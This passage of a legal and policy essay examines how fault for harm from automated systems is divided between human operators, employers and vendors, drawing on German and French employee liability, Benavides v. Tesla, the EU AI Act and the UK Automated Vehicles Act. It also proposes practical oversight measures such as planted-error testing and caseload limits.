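Even a grossly negligent employee doesn't always have to pay for all the damage. In a case the Federal Labour Court decided in 2010, a cleaner at a radiology practice tried to silence an alarm on an MRI scanner but pressed the wrong button and shut down the magnet, causing more than €40,000 in damage. The courts found her grossly negligent but limited her liability to a year's pay, €3,840.

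Under these rules, an officer in the benefits office whose mind wandered at the two-hundredth file would probably owe nothing. An officer who had stopped reading payslips because they always matched might owe part of the loss, and Carl might owe most of it.

The German rules apply only between employer and employee. A third party whom the employee has harmed can still sue the employee for the full amount. The employee can then demand that the employer cover its share, but if the employer is insolvent, the employee bears the whole loss. Public officials have better protection. Under the German constitution, the state generally pays for harm that officials negligently cause in exercising public authority, and it can recover the money from them only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

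France has distinguished an official's *personal fault* from a *fault of the service* since an 1873 case called *Pelletier*. A fault of the service is a failure in how the administration works, including the ordinary mistakes of its staff. The state compensates the victim, and the official owes nothing. An official commits a personal fault by acting out of malice or private interest, or by making a mistake too serious to excuse. Even then, victims can usually claim from the state if the fault was connected with the official's work, and the state can recover the money from the official.

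Both kinds of fault can contribute to one accident. In *Delville* (1951), a driver for a French ministry crashed a lorry while drunk, and the lorry's brakes were in bad condition. A civil court ordered him to compensate the victim. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, then ruled that the state had to bear half of the cost because of the brakes, even though drinking on the job is among the most serious kinds of operator misconduct.

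### Benavides v. Tesla

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed but relies on the driver to watch the road. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot was limited to 45 miles an hour on that kind of road, so McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* adds that he was on the phone with an airline, trying to book a flight. He dropped the phone and reached down for it.

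The car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and didn't brake. It ran through a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

McGee admitted that he had been looking down. He agreed that he would otherwise have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He also said he had known that it was his job, not the car's, to react to stop signs. But he had believed that Autopilot would stop for a parked car.

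Tesla had plenty of evidence that the driver supervised Autopilot poorly. In three months he had 23 "strikeouts", which disabled Autopilot when he ignored warnings to pay attention. He could get it back by shifting into park and then into drive, and he often did. On the night of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. According to the owner's manual, Autopilot's steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers switch it on elsewhere.

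Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla and, separately, McGee, who settled (Fortune, 2025). The judge, Beth Bloom, threw out claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let a jury hear the claims about Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings. According to Marquette University Law School, she let the plaintiffs argue that the design was defective because drivers could use Autopilot on roads it couldn't handle and because it did too little to make sure they were paying attention. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer lockout after each strikeout would have prevented the crash.

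In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Angulo's at $70 million. The division of the $129 million looks like this:

| | Full loss | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59.0m | $19.5m | $39.5m |
| Angulo | $70.0m | $23.1m | $46.9m |
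| Total | $129.0m | $42.6m | $86.4m |

Florida generally uses several liability, and its juries can assign fault to someone who is not a defendant. Tesla therefore owed only its own third of the compensation, and the plaintiffs could not collect McGee's $86.4 million share from it. The amount of his settlement is confidential, but few drivers could pay that much. If they had won no other award, the plaintiffs would probably have gone without most of the compensation the jury thought they deserved.

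But the jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter similar conduct, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had rejected the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million before the trial.

### The appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported the appeal in July (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, so the division of fault could change.

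In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups agree. They say the three features the plaintiffs wanted were not standard that year: limits on where Autopilot would work, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They add that such braking might have made cars stop for imaginary hazards and cause rear-end collisions.

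That is a fair point about the braking, but it is weaker for the other two features, because Cadillac had been selling a driver-assistance system with both since 2017. A longer lockout would not have needed new hardware.

It is less certain that these changes would have saved Benavides Leon. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, conceded that McGee might have been just as distracted without Autopilot. People also drop phones in ordinary cars. But a driver who knows the car isn't steering itself has a stronger reason to look up.

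The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla has no legal basis, and points out that the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. But Tesla's 33 per cent share of the fault is relative to McGee's, whereas punitive damages depend on how bad Tesla's own conduct was. A company can behave recklessly and still be less at fault than an even more reckless driver.

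Tesla has better arguments against the punitive damages. It says that Florida law allows them only for a reckless disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter, and that a Florida appeals court rejected them earlier in 2025 on a nearly identical record. It also says that state law caps them at three times the compensation Tesla itself owes, which would be about $128 million. If the Eleventh Circuit removed the punitive award but kept the rest of the verdict, Tesla would owe the plaintiffs $42.6 million.

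### Buying a system and being assigned to one

McGee's 67 per cent is a poor guide to the share of blame an employee would deserve, because he was in effect both operator and deployer. He bought the car, chose to use Autopilot on a road it was not meant for, and overrode its speed limit. Nobody set him a quota, and he could have switched the system off and driven home himself. The jury gave one figure for all of this, so nobody can separate the share for looking down from the share for the choices that made looking down so dangerous.

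Suppose instead that McGee had been a courier whose company supplied the car, told him to use Autopilot on every trip and expected him to answer calls while driving. The last five seconds would have been the same, and he would still deserve some blame for not looking up. But the company would have to compensate the victims for his negligence under vicarious liability, and it would deserve part of the 67 per cent for its own instructions.

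An employee also has less chance to learn from warnings if the employer keeps the records. McGee heard the chimes himself, but the benefits officer may never find out which of her approvals were wrong.

The jury assigned more of the fault to Tesla than Avery's mock jurors assigned to the company in his car experiments, but it had heard evidence about Tesla over a full trial. One verdict can't show whether juries generally correct for the tendency to blame the driver.

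### Calculating an officer's share

Nobody can check how the jury arrived at 67 per cent. The numbers in the benefits office example are invented, but they are precise enough to calculate a share, which helps to show what a tempered judgment might mean in money. No court treats this calculation as a rule.

Dana has the same job and caseload as Anna. Each day she fully checks 20 files chosen at random, then approves the other 220 unread while she plans a holiday. She catches 7.5 per cent of the errors. A diligent officer choosing files at random would have caught 15 per cent, and a properly staffed office would have caught 90 per cent.

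Dana's shortfall is the gap between what she caught and what she could have caught, which is 7.5 percentage points. The department's shortfall is the gap between what one diligent officer could have caught and what proper staffing would have allowed, which is 75 points. Dana's share is:

7.5 ÷ (7.5 + 75) = about 9 per cent

Over ten working days, the software makes 120 errors and Dana catches nine. If she had worked properly, she would have caught another nine, and five additional diligent officers would have caught a further 90. Her share of a $10,000 loss would be about $900.

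Now suppose the department has told Dana how to recognise the risky files, so that she could have caught 45 per cent of errors. Her shortfall rises to 37.5 points and the department's falls to 45, which makes her share about 45 per cent.

Finally, suppose Dana can't recognise the risky files, but the department should never have used the software. The department is then responsible for every error a diligent officer would have missed, including the ones that six officers would have missed, because it should not have exposed anyone to them. Its shortfall runs from 15 to 100 per cent.

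| | Dana's shortfall | Department's shortfall | Dana's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can't recognise risky files | 7.5 points | 75 points | 9% |
| She can recognise them | 37.5 points | 45 points | 45% |
| She can't recognise them, and the software was unfit | 7.5 points | 85 points | 8% |

Green's two conditions affect Dana's share very differently. Finding that the software was unfit moves it by only one point, because the department already bore nearly all of the loss. Whether she could recognise the risky files changes it fivefold, so if the parties argue about money, they should spend most of their time on that question.

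### What the calculation leaves out

The figure of 45 per cent may be too harsh on Dana. In a properly staffed office, someone would check every file, so it wouldn't matter whether she could pick out the risky ones. If she had neglected half of a random set of 40 files there, the office would have caught 82.5 per cent of errors instead of 90, a loss of 7.5 points. The other 30 points of her shortfall exist only because the department was short of staff.

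The department could reply that it told her which files were risky because it was short of staff, and that she ignored it. Both are right, since those 30 points needed both failures. If Dana and the department split those points equally, her share would be 22.5 of the 82.5 points, or about 27 per cent. A share of 9 or 45 per cent would assign all 30 points to one party, which would need a justification because both parties were necessary to cause that loss.

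The calculation also treats all shortfalls alike. Dana would have the same 7.5 points if she had spent the afternoon looking after a colleague who had collapsed. German courts would ask how careless she was before they made her pay anything, which seems the better order. The calculation leaves out the vendor too. If the vendor knew its software confused people with common names and didn't tell the department, it should bear part of the department's 75 points.

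A real claim would also concern one family and one file. If the file shows whether Dana opened it and whether it contained the warning signs, her share of that loss could be far above or below the average.

If the file can't settle the matter, a claimant generally still has to show that the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the loss. When Dana can't recognise risky files, 111 errors get past her in ten days. Nine of these are due to her laziness, 90 to short staffing, and 12 would have got past anyone. A family could use these averages to prove its case against the department, but not against Dana.

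When Dana can recognise the risky files, 45 of the 111 errors are due to her and 54 to the department's short staffing. Neither number is more than half, so a family that had to prove each party's fault separately might lose against both. Vicarious liability solves this problem because the department must pay for Dana's carelessness as well as its own, and the two together account for 99 of the 111 errors.

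### Would operators take less care?

One objection to tempering employees' liability is that people who don't pay for their mistakes may make more of them. The objection has some force, but the threat of damages was never much of a reason for most employees to be careful. An officer who can't afford a $50,000 judgment won't be ten times more careful to avoid one of $500,000.

Employers often pay damages on behalf of their employees. In *Police Indemnification* (2014), the law professor Joanna Schwartz studied civil-rights claims against police officers in 81 American jurisdictions between 2006 and 2011, and found that officers personally paid 0.02 per cent of the money that plaintiffs received. This could be evidence that officers have too little to lose. It also shows that a rule making operators fully liable may change very little in practice unless it stops employers from paying for them.

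Vicarious liability gives the employer a reason to make its staff careful, and the employer can do that better than a lawsuit can. It can plant errors to test whether staff catch them, retrain people, and dismiss someone like Carl before any family loses its income. Tempering doesn't have to protect him from damages, because the German rules would still let the department recover much of the loss from a grossly negligent employee.

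This answer depends on the employer noticing careless work and caring about the damages it has to pay. Uber could have watched Vasquez's videos and apparently didn't. In a government department, a central fund may pay the claims, so the manager who set the caseload may never hear about them. In that case, the threat of discipline or public criticism may do more than damages to change the manager's behaviour.

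### Would victims go without compensation?

Reducing the operator's share doesn't hurt victims if someone else has to pay them in full. Vicarious liability makes the employer pay when an employee was careless. *Strict liability*, which doesn't require fault, could also cover errors nobody could reasonably have prevented. If the department were strictly liable for wrongly stopping benefits, it would compensate the families harmed by the 12 errors that even six diligent officers would have missed. The department chose to use the software and saves money with it, so it is fairer for the department to bear the loss than for a family picked by chance.

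But governments can exempt themselves from liability. In the United States, a 1988 law protects federal employees from personal liability for negligence in the course of their work, and claimants must sue the government instead. The government has kept its immunity for many policy choices, which might include buying software or setting a caseload. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Smith* (1991) that an employee stays protected even when such immunity blocks the claim against the government, so the victim may have nobody to sue.

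Vicarious liability also usually covers only employees. A department could hire self-employed reviewers and argue that it isn't responsible for their carelessness. If the operator bought the system for personal use, as McGee did, there is no employer to hold liable. In such cases, reducing the operator's share of fault can leave the victim undercompensated unless a manufacturer or an insurer covers the difference. Under several liability, increasing that share can be just as bad for the victim. For example, each percentage point of fault the jury assigned to McGee reduced what the plaintiffs could collect from Tesla by $1.29 million.

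### Can employers and vendors hide behind one another?

Once the operator is no longer held liable, the department can blame the vendor for bad software, and the vendor can blame the department for misusing it. Joint and several liability protects the family from this dispute by letting the family collect the whole sum from the department and leave the department and vendor to argue about their shares.

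Courts and legislators can divide liability by asking who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should try to put costs on this *cheapest cost avoider*, who then has a reason to take the precaution if it is worth taking.

The principle doesn't always favour the operator. Carl could have prevented his family's loss by glancing at a payslip, which would have taken a few seconds. The vendor could probably prevent mix-ups between people with the same name most cheaply, by making the software flag them. For errors that only a full check reveals, the department can hire more officers or stop using the software. Who is best placed to prevent the harm can also change over time. The parties in *Benavides* agreed that McGee was in a better position than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds.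 But in the three months before that, Tesla could have locked him out of Autopilot after any of his 23 strikeouts.

Business groups object that this kind of liability punishes companies for adding safety features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that manufacturers will abandon new technology if a reckless user can make them pay hundreds of millions of dollars. Courts should take this objection seriously when a precaution has drawbacks, as braking for off-road hazards does. It is less persuasive against enforcing limits already in the manufacturer's manual, because the company itself decided that the feature wasn't safe to use outside them.

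Finding the cheapest cost avoider also requires evidence that the companies usually hold. Electrek reports that Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had said did not exist. According to Fortune, Tesla has said that it failed to hand over the evidence earlier by mistake, not deliberately. A family that has lost a few months of benefits is unlikely to hire a researcher to recover a vendor's deleted files.

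Many families will never claim, which weakens the department's incentive to prevent errors even where the law is on the families' side. Suppose that each error costs a family $1,000 and that one family in ten sues and wins. The department then pays an average of $100 per error, while preventing one would cost $167. If it cared only about its budget, it would leave a single officer with 240 files a day and pay the occasional claim.

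## Setting duties and protections before anything fails

A rule made in advance might change an operator's caseload where the threat of damages is too weak to do so. It can also record who is responsible for the operator's working conditions before a failure occurs.

The EU's AI Act assigns duties in advance to the organisations around the operator. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further for people at the controls of self-driving cars, protecting them from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

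### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, in its July 2026 text, requires the vendor to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. The vendor can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before a deployer acts on a match, two trained people must each confirm it separately. But EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from it, so a European in Robert Williams's position might not get the second check.

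The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

Neither article sets a maximum caseload or a minimum time per file. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures". A quota that makes those measures impossible doesn't serve that purpose, so a department would have a weak argument if it used this freedom to defend a quota of 240. It might still make the argument, and Anna would have to wait for a regulator or a court to reject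 it.

The Act contains almost nothing about Anna's own position. Its penalties apply to "operators", a term that in the Act includes deployers such as her department, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. She therefore can't be fined under the Act for the department's poor oversight. (The department may also be exempt, since each member state decides how far its public authorities can face fines.) But the Act doesn't protect her from dismissal, a civil claim or prosecution under national law. If her employer broke Article 26, she can use that as evidence that she had no fair chance to catch the error, and a court can decide how much weight to give it.

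A self-employed doctor who uses a diagnostic system in her own practice has even less protection. She can be both the deployer and the overseer, so she has the duty to arrange proper oversight.

### When the duties apply

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Their start dates now depend on the type of system and when it first went on sale or into use.

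| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits, hiring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date | Only if their design later changes significantly |
| Such older systems, if intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

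A benefits department that buys its software in 2026 and does not change its design could therefore wait until August 2030 to comply. Anna's successors might review files for more than three years before either article covers them.

A related duty has applied since February 2025, when Article 4 began requiring vendors and deployers to attend to their staff's "AI literacy". The 2026 amendments weakened that duty, so employers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An employer could comply and still have reviewers who don't know how the system fails.

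### Making people aware of automation bias

Article 14 also requires the vendor to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act names. They doubt that the vendor is the right party to hold this duty. The vendor controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload and the working environment, which also affect how readily people defer to a machine. They think Article 26 can plausibly be read as giving deployers a matching duty, at least for the causes deployers control. The article doesn't mention automation bias, so this reading could fail.

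Awareness may also do little good. A vendor could display a message each morning reminding Anna not to trust the software too much, but she would still have only two minutes per file. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice isn't enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and that vendors should have to take measures that reduce the bias. The trial of AI-trained physicians supports their argument, since the physicians still did worse when a chatbot gave them flawed advice.

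A vendor worried about automation bias might overcorrect by encouraging operators to reject more recommendations, including correct ones, even where the software is more accurate than they are.

Proving that automation bias caused a particular mistake is also difficult. One wrong approval is rarely enough proof, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting the work afterwards would usually cost too much. They think courts will rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the operator was told and how long each file stayed open. Operators therefore have a reason to care about record-keeping long before a dispute.

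The Act exempts certain Annex III systems from these duties if they pose no significant risk, such as some that only check a person's completed assessment. The vendor itself decides whether its system qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people can over-rely on a system meant only to support them. Systems that profile people can't be exempted, so the benefits software probably wouldn't qualify, but other tools with a human reviewer might.

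Complying with the AI Act also doesn't prove that a human made the decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender draws heavily on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a department could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make automated decisions. If they are right, the department can't rely on Anna's signature to show that she made the decision.

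### Two liability directives, one of them withdrawn

The EU has also changed who pays when software injures someone. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, and its preamble mentions AI systems (quoted in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*). Under the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, a day earlier than the "after 9 December 2026" given in many summaries. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a later update modifies them substantially, according to Product Law Perspective (2026).

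The most useful rule for operators is that a manufacturer's liability to an injured person stays the same when a defect and someone else's mistake together cause the injury. Suppose a diagnostic program misses a bleed because of a defect and a radiologist carelessly misses it too. The patient can still claim the full loss from the manufacturer. This removes one reason for the manufacturer to blame the radiologist, but national law may give it another by letting it recover part of the money from her or her hospital.

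Courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that its product is defective if it refuses. These protections don't help a family that has lost only its income.

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped victims sue over carelessness. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, so victims wouldn't have had to prove how the software worked. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

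Even if the proposal had passed, it would have left out most of the operators discussed so far. Its preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person made the decision, on the grounds that the harm could be traced to a human act. That assumption creates moral crumple zones. Without the proposal, claims over careless oversight depend on each country's own law.

### Immunity under the Automated Vehicles Act

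The UK's Automated Vehicles Act lets the government authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. Some of these cars will still need a person in the driving seat, called the *user-in-charge*. While the car is driving itself, that person can't be convicted of an offence arising from how it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, takes responsibility for the driving instead, and the government can fine the company or withdraw the car's authorisation.

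The car may ask the person to take over, which the Act calls a *transition demand*. It must do so in a way the person can be expected to notice, and it must leave them enough time to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and deal with the situation if nobody responds. If the person hasn't taken over when the time runs out, the immunity ends.

The Act doesn't specify the number of seconds. For comparison, United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping give a driver at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop on its own, except in a severe failure. Uber's test car alerted Rafaela Vasquez 0.2 seconds before it hit Elaine Herzberg.

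The user-in-charge keeps the duties that a person can carry out without watching the road, such as having insurance, making sure children wear seat belts, and staying sober and awake enough to respond to a request. The immunity covers only criminal offences, so victims can still get compensation. Under a 2018 law, the insurer of a self-driving car pays them and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

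Drivers can't rely on this yet. In June 2025 the government said it would bring the full Act into force from the second half of 2027, after small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services starting in spring 2026.

### Which approach protects operators better

The British approach protects the people it covers much more strongly than the AI Act does. A user-in-charge doesn't have to persuade a jury that the car was badly designed, because the law has already assigned the driving to the company. The AI Act would give Anna only an argument, and she would have to find the evidence for it in her employer's files.

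But the British Act achieves this by taking away the job of constant monitoring, so it protects only people who can safely stop watching. George McGee's Tesla needed a driver to watch the road, so the Act would have treated him as an ordinary driver, with no immunity. The same would be true of Vasquez, who was testing an unfinished system. The AI Act at least covers the larger group who have to keep watching.

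Full immunity for that group would be a mistake because it would protect Carl as well as Anna. A department could instead copy the British idea of a workable request. The software would send each officer up to 40 files a day with the reason for doubting each one, and she would have 12 minutes to check each file. She would be responsible for those files, and the department for the other 200. If the 40 files contained half of the day's 12 errors, a diligent officer would catch 5.4 errors, as before, but nobody could blame her for an error in a file she never received. She would lose that protection if she ignored a file the software sent her.

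This works only if the software can reliably flag doubtful cases. Someone has to check that before launch, as the British authorisation process is supposed to do for cars. Otherwise families would still face the same errors, even though the department had protected its officers.

A deployer can protect its operators without waiting for legislation. It can test the oversight, set the caseload from the results, give operators authority to stop the system, record what they report, and agree in advance how to investigate failures. The order matters because the deployer can only guess at a workable caseload before testing, and authority to stop the system is of little use to operators who don't have time to find a reason to use it.

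### Test the oversight with planted errors

Before launch, the department should take past files whose correct answers it knows, add the kinds of errors the software makes, and mix these files into an ordinary day's work. It should repeat the test at several caseloads. Officers should know that tests take place but not which files are tests, and the system must stop test decisions from reaching real families. Some test files also need correct recommendations, because an officer who rejected everything would find every planted error.

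*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares this kind of testing with checklists. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has received training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Anna's department could tick all three boxes while she missed 85 per cent of the errors. Testing measures whether she catches them, but it needs people who can design a study, and the results may not carry over to another workplace.

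A small firm can fairly object to the cost of testing, but the objection is weaker for a benefits department, which already has thousands of old files to test with. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with tests where a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. For decisions that can leave a family without income, the department should test whatever the checklist shows, and test again after a major software update or a change in the caseload.

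Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of how often officers catch them. If officers catch 3 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 36 per cent. If they catch 15 of 100, the range narrows to about 9 to 23 per cent. Planting two errors a day for each of ten officers would produce the larger sample in a five-day week.

A later inquiry could use these results to estimate what a diligent officer could have caught. But an employer could run the test on a quiet day with 40 files, record a detection rate of 90 per cent, and cite it as evidence against an officer who had 240. The record should state the caseload, the kinds of errors, the software version and the time allowed. Staff representatives should get a copy before anything goes wrong.

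### Set the caseload from the results

Suppose the tests produce the results below. The figures are invented and based on officers working the full eight hours without breaks.

| Files per officer per day | Errors caught | Officers needed for 240 files | Errors missed, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 15% | 1 | 10.2 |
| 120 | 40% | 2 | 7.2 |
| 60 | 75% | 4 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 90% | 6 | 1.2 |

Each officer costs $300 a day. Adding a second officer prevents three errors a day, at a cost of $100 per error prevented. Going from two officers to four costs about $143 per error prevented, and going from four to six costs about $333. If an error costs a family $1,000, all of these increases are worth the money.

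A named senior manager should choose a row and sign for it. If that manager chooses the first row, investigators will know who accepted that about ten errors a day would reach families, without having to infer it from the approvals of an officer who had no say in the choice.

In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on AI in public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) recommend dedicated oversight staff with enough time and support to analyse and overturn decisions. They also note that agencies often adopt these systems to handle large volumes of work more efficiently. Proper checking may use up most of the savings. If it does, the software isn't worth buying, and it is better for the agency to find that out before launch.

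An employer can defeat this step by setting an official limit of 40 files but promoting officers who finish 240. It can also tell officers they "may take as long as they need" while giving them a daily target. Inquiries should therefore compare the written limit with the number of files officers closed and with what their managers said about slow work.

Too much work may also lead reviewers to stop reviewing. In the opinion column *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. McClune attributes their use of AI to the volume of work, but this is only a guess. Still, if officers' review times fall sharply, their department should find out how they are doing the work before treating the change as an improvement.

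### Give operators written authority to stop

The AI Act requires the vendor to provide a way to halt the system, but it doesn't guarantee that the operator may use it without asking a manager. Many firms treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of oversight, according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. A chart that shows who an operator reports to may not show whether either person can stop the system.

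In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS points out that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Operators should have written authority both to reject a single recommendation and to pause the whole system. The document should give examples of when to pause, such as after finding three mismatched employment records in one morning, and name the person who decides when to restart. It should also state that nobody will be penalized for a reasonable pause that turns out to be unnecessary. The European Data Protection Supervisor notes that operators may fear overriding a system whose recommendation later proves correct.

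What happens during a pause matters just as much. An officer can stop the system without hurting anyone if payments continue while the files wait, but she will reasonably hesitate if a pause freezes every claim.

The document would show an inquiry who had the power to prevent the harm. But it is also the easiest of these protections to turn against the operator, because her employer can produce it afterwards and ask why she didn't use that power. The department should therefore hold drills in which officers pause the system and managers respond. It should also record every real pause and what happened to the person who ordered it. If no officer has ever paused the system while the software was making 12 errors a day, an inquiry should ask why before it assumes they were careless.

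### Record overrides and objections

For each override, the record should include what the officer saw, what she changed and why. The software can save most of this automatically. Officers also need a separate way to object to the system itself, because those objections concern more than one file. If Anna reports that the software confuses people with the same name, a designated manager should have to reply within a fixed time, perhaps ten working days, and either fix the problem or explain why not.

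A dated reply to Colleen Taylor's objections would have shown which manager knew about the problem and when, though it might not have ended Robodebt.

These records can also protect the wrong people. An empty objections folder may mean that nobody saw a problem, or that officers stopped objecting after someone who complained lost a promotion. Employers shouldn't treat silence as agreement unless they can show they answered earlier objections without punishing anyone. Officers also need to be able to keep copies of their objections, with claimants' details removed, because otherwise the employer holds the only evidence in their favour.

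Article 26 requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short. A family might spend that long on an appeal before anyone suspects the software. It would be safer to keep the logs until the deadline for appeals and lawsuits has passed and to strictly limit who can read them, since they contain claimants' private information and a minute-by-minute record of officers' work.

### Agree how to review incidents

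The department should decide before launch who will investigate a failure and what they will examine. Just culture reviews provide a model for judging the operator's conduct, but the written terms should put the choice of system and the caseload first. They should also give investigators access to the planted-error results. The contract should require the vendor to hand over error reports and software records, because investigators may otherwise have almost no information about the program, despite having plenty about Anna.

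Operators need to know how the department will use what they say. The department can require them to explain what happened and still promise not to treat an apology as an admission of fault. It can put both terms in the same document as its promise to indemnify them for ordinary mistakes.

For AI agents that act over long periods, the agreement should cover more than the final action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* distinguishes failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and responsibility may lie in a different place for each.

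An inquiry can compare the investigation with the terms agreed beforehand to see whether managers narrowed it once they knew what it might find. But those terms can themselves be too narrow. If the department defines an "incident" as a breach of procedure by staff, every investigation will start with an officer, and a quota that everyone obeyed will never count as an incident. Harm to claimants is a better trigger for an investigation. For example, the department could open a review whenever appeals restore payments to ten families in a month, even if every officer followed the rules.
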